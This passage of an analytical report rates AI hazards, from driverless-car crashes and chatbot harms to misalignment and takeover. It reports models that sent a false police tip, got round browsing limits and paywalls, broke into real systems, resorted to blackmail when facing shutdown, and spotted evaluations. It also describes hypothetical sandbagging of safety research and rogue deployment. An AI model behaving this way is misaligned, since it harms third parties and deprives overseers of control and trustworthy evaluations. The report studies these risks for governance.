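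The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before braking, because Uber had built in a delay out of concern about false alarms. Uber had also deactivated the car's Volvo emergency brake. More than four seconds were lost because the software failed to recognize the emergency sooner, and Uber's decisions ruled out braking that might have helped in the last second.

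The NTSB named the operator, rather than either of these, as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* quotes the board's chairman calling the errors of the car and its operator "symptoms of a deeper problem". His comment is compatible with the story about commercial pressure, but the official explanation is that the braking delay was there because of false alarms. The two explanations could both be true, since a car that brakes for no reason would also look bad in a demonstration.

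A regulator can therefore know who was running a car long before people agree on why it crashed. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. When nobody is in the driver's seat, the obvious one to hold responsible is the company that runs the car. Visibility and attributability both score 3.

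Cars that only assist a driver are harder to monitor. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted the company after a month. Ford's data link could monitor BlueCruise but was not designed to transmit crash data.

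Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of cars with automated driving systems. They must report the more serious crashes within five days and the others monthly. Espeland (2026), an analyst at the agency, used these reports to count 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which the system had been driving at some point in the previous 30 seconds.

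That total can't show whether the cars are safe, because companies don't have to report how far they drive. Several companies may also report the same crash, and NHTSA has called the overall number of reports "not a meaningful safety metric". According to a Department of Transportation document, an earlier version of the order covered every crash of an automated car, while the revised order leaves out some minor crashes, so the count could fall even if the driving doesn't improve.

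Calculating a crash rate requires someone to supply the mileage. The best attempt so far is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It reviews descriptions of 736 crashes and counts only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human operator, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive gives for human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

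The comparison has limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study and often travel empty, which reduces injuries. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an advantage that ranges from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, though Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because it had no mileage for them. Still, a legal duty to report, an agreed unit and a regular official count are enough for a measurability score of 3.

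Warning time also scores 3. Fleets expand city by city, and a regulator can stop them quickly. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

### Chatbot harm to vulnerable people

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The company replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using it.

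Both sides relied on the same conversations but disagreed about what would have happened without them, which can't be determined from a transcript. The law is also unsettled on who must act on the warning signs. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a case of misuse, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

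The number of lawsuits grew quickly in 2026. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June (The Straits Times, 2026, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*). Florida sued the same month, and in September a federal judge sent its case back to a state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 14 October eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits, so nine state courts are due to hear many of the same claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

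The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed four more private suits in San Francisco that day, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It had already filed about a dozen against OpenAI, and a coordinated proceeding in California now handles many of them. In a suit that doesn't involve suicide, described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

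Some families may get compensation without any court deciding what caused a death. In January 2026 Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and Google agreed to settle several cases, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. The state suits may also avoid much of the difficulty of proving what caused a death. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the main charge in these suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. To prove that, a state mostly needs evidence of what the company promised and knew, which is easier to get than proof of why one person died.

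The states also treat the flattering, human-like manner of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. If they are right, a court could reasonably blame the company, even though nobody meant users to die. Attributability is 2, since the company's name is on the product but its share of the harm is hard to prove. Visibility is also 2, because a family knows about a death immediately, but nobody learns of the chatbot's role unless someone reads the conversations.

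Measurability is worse. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about nine in every 100,000. If a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at that rate, about 90,000 users will do so each year even if chatbots have no effect, so we could learn very little about the harm chatbots cause from a count of users who died. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure measures how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, some of whom may be better off for it. Other companies can define the problem differently or publish nothing, so there is no agreed unit and the score is 1.

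The first widely reported American lawsuit, over the Florida boy, was filed in October 2024. A company can change a model within days, while a chatbot law takes a year or more. But without a measure of the harm, nobody can say when it will reach a national scale, or whether it already has. Warning time gets a 2 because it is so uncertain how the time needed to respond compares with the time before the harm reaches that scale.

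### Errors and bias in automated decisions

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning model to pick out applications for childcare benefit that might be wrong or fraudulent. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the model's output didn't explain the scores. Parents who had made small mistakes in their paperwork could have to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, and each family saw only its own file.

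The pattern emerged because one lawyer happened to see many of the files. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to many parents who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases and noticed how similar they were. The national ombudsman criticised the families' treatment in August 2017, and the affair became national news over the next two years. The Dutch privacy regulator did not conclude that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory until July 2020. It took about four years for the injustice to be officially recognised, and seven for the model's part in it. The government resigned in January 2021.

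The model was only part of the cause. Human investigators had singled out the Eindhoven agency, and officials had interpreted the law as requiring full repayment. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) groups the affair with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically claimed back supposed welfare overpayments, and with the British Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software. In all three, organisations trusted automated outputs without an independent audit or appeal. Horizon was ordinary software, so this kind of failure can happen without AI.

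One person's experience can also suggest a pattern that isn't there. In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. This looked like sex discrimination, but New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

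Some AI accidents are hard to detect. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. No patient could have discovered the problem from a single score, and most didn't know they had been scored.

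Visibility is therefore 1. Attributability is 3, because once somebody has found the pattern, it is clear which agency, bank or hospital made the decisions. For example, the Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Accidents of this kind are almost the reverse of deepfake fraud, where the victim soon notices the harm but the police struggle to find the culprit.

An auditor with access to the records can measure errors, but has to choose which errors to compare. Suppose an agency checks two groups of 1,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong in group A and 100 in group B. A model catches 80% of the wrong claims in each group, and half the claims it flags in each group are wrong. By those measures it treats the groups alike, but it flags 160 of the 800 correct claims in group A (20%) and 80 of the 900 in group B (about 9%). An honest claimant in group A is therefore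 more than twice as likely to face an investigation. Auditors could reasonably disagree about whether this model is biased, and no country routinely publishes such figures for all the systems in use. The measurability score is 2.

Warning time scores 1. By the time the Dutch authorities had convincing evidence about the model, tens of thousands of parents had already suffered, and compensation came too late to save some of their homes and marriages. Regular audits could give much earlier warning, but only if somebody orders them before there is a scandal.

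### What incident databases miss

Several organisations try to collect reports of AI accidents and misuse. The best known collection is the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a case, usually by sending a link to a news story. Editors then decide whether an AI system plausibly contributed to harm or nearly did, and group reports of the same event into one incident. Researchers later label some incidents by the kind of harm, the industry and the technology involved.

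AIAAIC, another public repository, contains about 1,009 incidents, according to Le and colleagues. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies more on software to find and classify news articles, which makes it faster but more dependent on what newspapers choose to cover.

Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database, counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These are small numbers. The American regulator requires companies to report driverless-car crashes, and they reported an average of about 370 a year, roughly as many as the database recorded in 2025 across all uses of AI worldwide.

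The 55% rise in 2025 doesn't show that AI became 55% more harmful, because the count depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. If the true number of incidents rose by 10% and the share reported went from 10% to 14%, the count would rise by 54%. Reporting could easily improve that much as journalists take more interest in AI and lawyers publicise their cases. New legal duties to report incidents will probably raise the count again. Use of AI is also growing fast, so the number of incidents could rise while the risk per use falls.

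Databases that rely on news reports are best at capturing dramatic events that happen on a particular day. A wrongful refusal of credit rarely makes the news. Some events become public only if a company discloses them, as Anthropic did when its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites.

Le and colleagues defined seven pathways by which AI governance can fail, then checked whether 26 reports from the AI Incident Database fitted any of them. Only seven did. The other 19 were about product harms, such as biased outputs, a self-driving crash, a wrongful arrest and an error by a welfare algorithm.

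Only three of the seven pathways appeared: developers who operate beyond a regulator's jurisdiction, visible violations that nobody has the power to punish, and the uncontrolled spread of openly released models. The four missing ones were leaks of dangerous capabilities, rules that lag behind the technology, rivalry that speeds up development, and widespread dependence on a single provider. The paper's examples of these four come from historical cases and policy documents instead.

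With only 26 reports, some pathways could be missing by chance. If a pathway accounted for 5% of the whole database, a random sample of 26 reports would miss it about a quarter of the time. The result is still plausible, because the missing pathways mostly develop over months or years and involve many organisations, so there may be no single incident to submit.

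## How legible is misalignment?

AI developers hold most of the evidence of misalignment on their own computers. When Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved on real websites in 2026, Anthropic had transcripts of what it did, while the websites' operators saw at most an odd message. Many researchers worry more about a takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain power that people cannot take back. No takeover has happened, so this risk needs a separate rating from the misbehaviour of current models.

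| Hazard | Visibility | Attributability | Measurability | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour of current models | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Takeover by misaligned systems | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For current models, the warning time again ends when irreversible damage reaches a national scale. For a takeover, it ends when people can no longer regain control, even if nobody has been harmed by then.

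### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 an automated test sent Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to randomly selected web pages, where it had to think up tasks and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model filled in the form and claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer.

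The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the event. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The police called the delay, which they put at two months, "unacceptable".

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this case and three other kinds of unintended action. Claude models had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw. They had also reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet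 access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

It is unclear whether the false tip counts as misalignment. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. If the model did not know that its developers would object to an invented witness statement, this was an accident. The model that got at paid data without paying is a clearer case of misalignment, because it met a restriction and went around it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviours as forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Developers want their models to finish tasks, so this looks like a useful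 habit that training has made too strong.

Visibility scores 2. The tip was easy to recognise once somebody read the logs, but the police would probably never have connected a piece of spam with an AI company. Attributability scores 3, because Anthropic could name the model, the date and the instructions it had given. That score would be lower if most misbehaviour came from open models running on private computers, where nobody else keeps a log.

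Counting these cases is harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, it found four incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, or about one per 120 million transcripts. Both figures may be right, since most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Neither measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

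People also disagree about how to classify these events. The OECD's incident monitor, in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes three of the four break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. Anthropic calls Claude's actions in all four misaligned. One agency could therefore record an event as an accident while another records it as misalignment. Misalignment scores 2 for measurability.

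### How much do these cases tell us about a takeover?

To take over, a system would need an aim that outlasted any single task, the skill to gain and keep power, and probably the ability to hide what it was doing. The known incidents show little of this. In the four break-ins, which Anthropic examines in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains. Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been set and never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal the evidence.

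Cases in which an AI breaks rules to finish its assigned task are only indirect evidence about a takeover. They show that the AI will break rules, but not that it plans to seize control.

The evidence still has some value, because a takeover would require systems that override the limits people set, and current training evidently doesn't remove that tendency. When Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real-world harm had become more likely. Confusion about what was real therefore does not fully explain the break-ins.

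METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has looked more directly at whether AI systems could escape their developers' control. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The report examines whether an AI agent could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that it runs somewhere without the company's knowledge or permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment in pursuit of goals of their own, such as getting more computing power. But they were too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage "for now". The same companies have since released stronger models.

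A takeover scores 1 for visibility because the preparations would happen inside computer systems that few people can inspect, and the AI would have a reason to hide them. (Chin distinguishes a sudden loss of control from a gradual one, which needs no scheming system and is closer to a structural risk.) It scores 2 for attributability. Investigators could probably trace a failed attempt to a particular model, and so to its developer, unless copies had spread or several companies' systems had taken part. After a successful one, there might be no court left to hold anyone responsible.

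### What can developers see that regulators cannot?

Even developers tend to find only the problems they look for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three break-ins and disclosed them on 30 July.

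The search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's staff noticed the omission in August, while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic owned the logs, but nobody there had known about the break-in for about seven months, and staff found it because a rival's disclosure and an outside review had made people look. Anthropic extended the search to 481 million transcripts only after this discovery. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude itself reviewed.

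A government can see some of this if it runs its own tests. AISI saw Mythos 5 misbehave and reported it in August without relying on Anthropic's logs. It also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring that let it resume most testing about eight weeks later. But few countries have an institute like this, and its tests don't show what models do inside the companies that build them.

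METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives the best view inside the company. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters here because faster progress leaves a regulator less time between an early sign of misalignment and a system capable of a takeover. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

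The public got that conclusion without most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help other developers do the same. But a regulator could read the evidence in confidence without competitors seeing it.

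What companies leave out of their public reports can change a reader's impression. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave its research as large but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. None of this makes the public statement false, but a regulator who had read only the public version would have thought that the boost was further below twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models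 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), praises Anthropic for giving METR access and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company to see what remains undisclosed. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) But a subpoena wouldn't supply the expertise to interpret the documents. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain what to make of it. METR spent roughly half a person-year studying one question at one company, and few regulators could do that for every developer. Laws that make companies report serious incidents will help, but they won't reveal break-ins that the companies haven't detected.

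The warning time for current misbehaviour scores 2, because the comparison between warning time and response time is too uncertain for a higher score. Developers can respond quickly, as Anthropic did when it turned off internet access. But developers also took almost three months to tell the police about one incident and about seven months to notice another. Nobody knows how long it will be before a similar incident does serious damage.

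### What do alignment tests measure?

Developers also look for misalignment before incidents happen, by building situations in which a model has an opportunity and a reason to misbehave and counting how often it does. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes one such test, which was meant to show what an agent does when it believes that its employer is hiding a serious danger. Claude Opus 4.5 played "Atlas", an assistant on a fictional AI safety team at Anthropic, with access to staff messages and research files and instructions to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting results in a safety evaluation of an upcoming model, raised them with its team, and then decided to email Anthropic's chief executive.

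These tests measure behaviour in a particular imagined situation. Anthropic says they are meant to find concrete examples of otherwise abstract threats, such as an agent that alters records or hides a change to code, so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards. They are useful for that, but much less informative about what a model would do in a situation nobody has thought of, or with powers that no model has yet.

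The best-known example is a blackmail test from 2025. A model working at a fictional company learned from emails that it was about to be shut down and that an executive was having an affair. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested, while Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have had perfect scores. But Haiku 4.5 also sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so its good behaviour in the blackmail test evidently didn't carry over to a more mundane exercise with web forms.

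There was already a reason to doubt the perfect score. In the document released with Haiku 4.5 and quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to report full results from the blackmail test and two similar ones because it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. The model had often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic thought the model probably suspected this even when it didn't say so.

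By late 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

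A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. In 1,000 test runs, it suspects a test in 960 and misbehaves in about four of the other 40. The evaluators report a rate of 0.4%, when the rate in real use could be 25 times as high. They could look only at those 40 runs, but four cases out of 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 24%, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without saying so.

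The real distortion could be much smaller. A model that considers whether it is being tested may conclude that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In the four break-ins, Claude had been told that everything was simulated, and a model that believes this has less reason to be careful about whom it attacks. So a regulator can't correct a test score by adding an allowance for suspicion, because it may be unclear whether the score is too high or too low.

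Some misbehaviour would be hard to find even outside alignment tests. In another invented example, a model secretly puts less effort into safety research than into other work. Its developer gives it 1,000 coding tasks from safety research and 1,000 from other work, all equally hard. It completes 120 of the safety tasks and 200 of the others.

No single failure on a safety task would reveal this, because the model fails 80% of the time even on the other tasks. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the two sets of tasks. A regulator would have no reason to make the comparison, and a customer would just think the model wasn't very good at the job.

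The reason for the underperformance would matter too. A model might hold back because training had left it with objections to some of the work, which is very different from planning to seize power. It would still be worrying if the model hid its reluctance instead of refusing openly, especially if its developer relied on it for research meant to keep later systems safe.

AISI's researchers find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

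The risk of a takeover scores 1 for measurability. Many tests exist, but nobody has shown that scores on any of them rise as a takeover becomes more likely, and experts' estimates of the probability differ too widely to serve as a measure.

### Would a takeover come with a warning?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with hostile aims behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and stops once it is strong enough to win. He imagined a period in which each smarter generation of AI has fewer accidents than the last, so people conclude, sensibly but wrongly, that smarter systems are safer. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would have to align a dangerously capable system on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

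Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky that year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted the point about the first critical try but argued that people can learn from experiments and failures before it. On this view, systems will probably cause smaller harms while they are still too weak to cause large ones, and developers can study those failures and improve their methods.

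How visible misalignment is depends largely on whether AI systems try to deceive people before they are good at it. If they do, people will catch some of the early, clumsy attempts. If a system acquires hostile aims only once it is capable enough to see that it should wait, or if capabilities grow so fast that the clumsy period lasts a few weeks, there may be no such attempts to catch.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Claude's unintended actions on real websites are the kind of small failure that Christiano's argument predicts, and Anthropic did find them. But the police heard about the false tip only after almost three months, and a model that can recognise a test already has one of the abilities it would need for a treacherous turn. The lack of concealment in Anthropic's four break-ins is only mildly reassuring, because nobody knows how many successful concealments a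 search of the logs would miss.

Christiano expects warnings, but in *My views on "doom"* (2023) he still put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Warnings help only if developers and governments act on them in time.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of fears like this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and organisations to trust it with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system with dangerous habits should therefore fail before it is trusted with important decisions. They regard deception as a serious engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

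The incidents of 2026 make part of this answer less convincing. Testers gave Mythos 5 a hacking task and an internet connection before they knew whether it would stay within the exercise, rather than extending trust gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But Anthropic reported little real-world harm from the website incidents, and both it and AISI tightened their controls within months, which is roughly how people learn to manage other dangerous technologies.

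A regulator also has to find the warning convincing, but each of these incidents has an innocent explanation, such as a misconfigured network, vague instructions or too much persistence. Suppose the point of no return is 36 months away, and a law binding all the leading developers would take 24 months to pass and bring into force. The regulator then has 12 months to become convinced. A score of 3 is impossible because it requires 48 months of warning, which is longer than the 36 months available. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right, convincing evidence may never come in time. Warning time therefore scores 1, although it would deserve more if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change.

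Biological weapons scored 2 on this criterion despite similar uncertainty. A tester can usually find out whether a model can help with laboratory work by asking it to, but finding out whether it would seize power if it could requires evidence that the model might have a strong incentive to withhold.

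## How legible are structural risks?

Structural risks all score 1 for attributability, almost by definition, but they differ considerably on the other three criteria. Governments publish employment figures every month, so debates about AI and jobs can draw on plenty of data. Nobody publishes comparable figures for gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them.

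| Hazard | Visibility | Attributability | Measurability | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Competition that rewards haste | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concentration of power | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the warning time ends depends on the hazard. People who lose a job can usually find another, so the warning time for job displacement ends when a large group of workers has missed out on careers that a later recovery won't give back. Haste makes accidents, misuse and misalignment more likely, so its warning time again ends when there is irreversible damage on a national scale. For concentrated power and gradual disempowerment, it ends when people have lost the means to reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly locates the existential danger in permanently losing the means to revise decisions,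 not in AI doing a task that people used to do.

### Job displacement

American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and records the reasons employers give for cuts. Employers blamed AI for 28% of the November cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That was 20,992 jobs, more than 16 times the October figure, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

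The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI depends on when companies announce their plans and what they choose to say about them, so a 16-fold rise in one month doesn't mean that AI became 16 times as good at replacing people. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and an announcement like that can put several years of cuts into one month's figures. Employers may also exaggerate AI's role, since investors would probably rather hear that a company is replacing staff with AI than that its sales are poor.

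Workers report far more job losses to AI than employers do. In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, and another 3% to 4% weren't sure, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Roughly 160 million people work in the United States, so 3% would be nearly five million. Employers have blamed AI for only 214,218 cuts since Challenger began tracking that reason in 2023, less than a twentieth as many. Part of the gap exists because Challenger counts only publicly announced cuts, and some workers may be wrong about why they lost their jobs.

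Neither method can count a job that a company never advertised. This is a serious gap, because the best evidence of an effect concerns hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing their jobs any faster. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found something similar in France, where permanent hires of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But terminations fell too, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people overall as other firms.

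*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and reported that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other occupations, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Experienced workers saw no such fall. A relative decline can be larger than the share of jobs lost. If exposed occupations went from 100,000 young workers to 92,000 while the others grew from 100,000 to 109,500, the relative decline would be 16%, although only 8% of the exposed jobs had gone. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) miscites the figure as a 16% rise in unemployment. Employment in an occupation can fall without unemployment rising, since somebody who can't get a programming job may take one in a shop.

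Other researchers have looked for an effect on employment and not found one. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, thought that 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly that summer compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu got the same result when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking for one. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) describes an October analysis in which the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, also found no clear link between AI use and employment.

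These results are compatible if AI has slowed the hiring of young people in some occupations, but by too little to change the average for all graduates. That seems the most likely explanation, though higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology could account for part of the slowdown since 2022. The payroll study is less open to this objection than most, because its result holds when the researchers leave out technology firms.

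Even with perfect data on hiring, it would be hard to tell which changes AI caused. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) splits the effect of adopting AI into two parts. A firm that becomes more productive may want more workers of every kind, while the change in what the work involves raises demand for some kinds and lowers it for others. Adoption can also affect jobs at firms that don't use AI. Suppose a company uses AI to cut its prices and takes customers from a rival, which then lays off 15 people. AI caused those layoffs, even though the rival doesn't use it and the company that does has laid off nobody.

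Job displacement therefore scores 1 for attributability, and 2 for visibility because it takes specialists to establish AI's part. It also scores 2 for measurability. Employment statistics are among the best in public life, but nobody can say how much job displacement involves AI. Deepfake fraud also scored 2, because there are good figures for fraud as a whole but not for the share involving AI.

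Official figures would at least show a collapse in employment within a month or two. American unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, so no collapse had happened by then. Governments can also replace lost wages quickly. In 2020 Britain opened its furlough scheme a month after announcing it. The scheme paid most of the wages of people who could not work during the pandemic. Rebuilding careers takes far longer. Irwin and colleagues point to "Engel's Pause", the period from about 1790 to 1830 when output per British worker grew rapidly but real wages stagnated. New and better jobs eventually came, but the pause lasted about 40 years, which is a whole working life. Warning time scores 2 because it is so unclear which of these responses a government would need.

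### Competition that rewards haste

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its new models for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be true, so a regulator who knew how long the testing took would still not know whether OpenAI had become more efficient or less careful.

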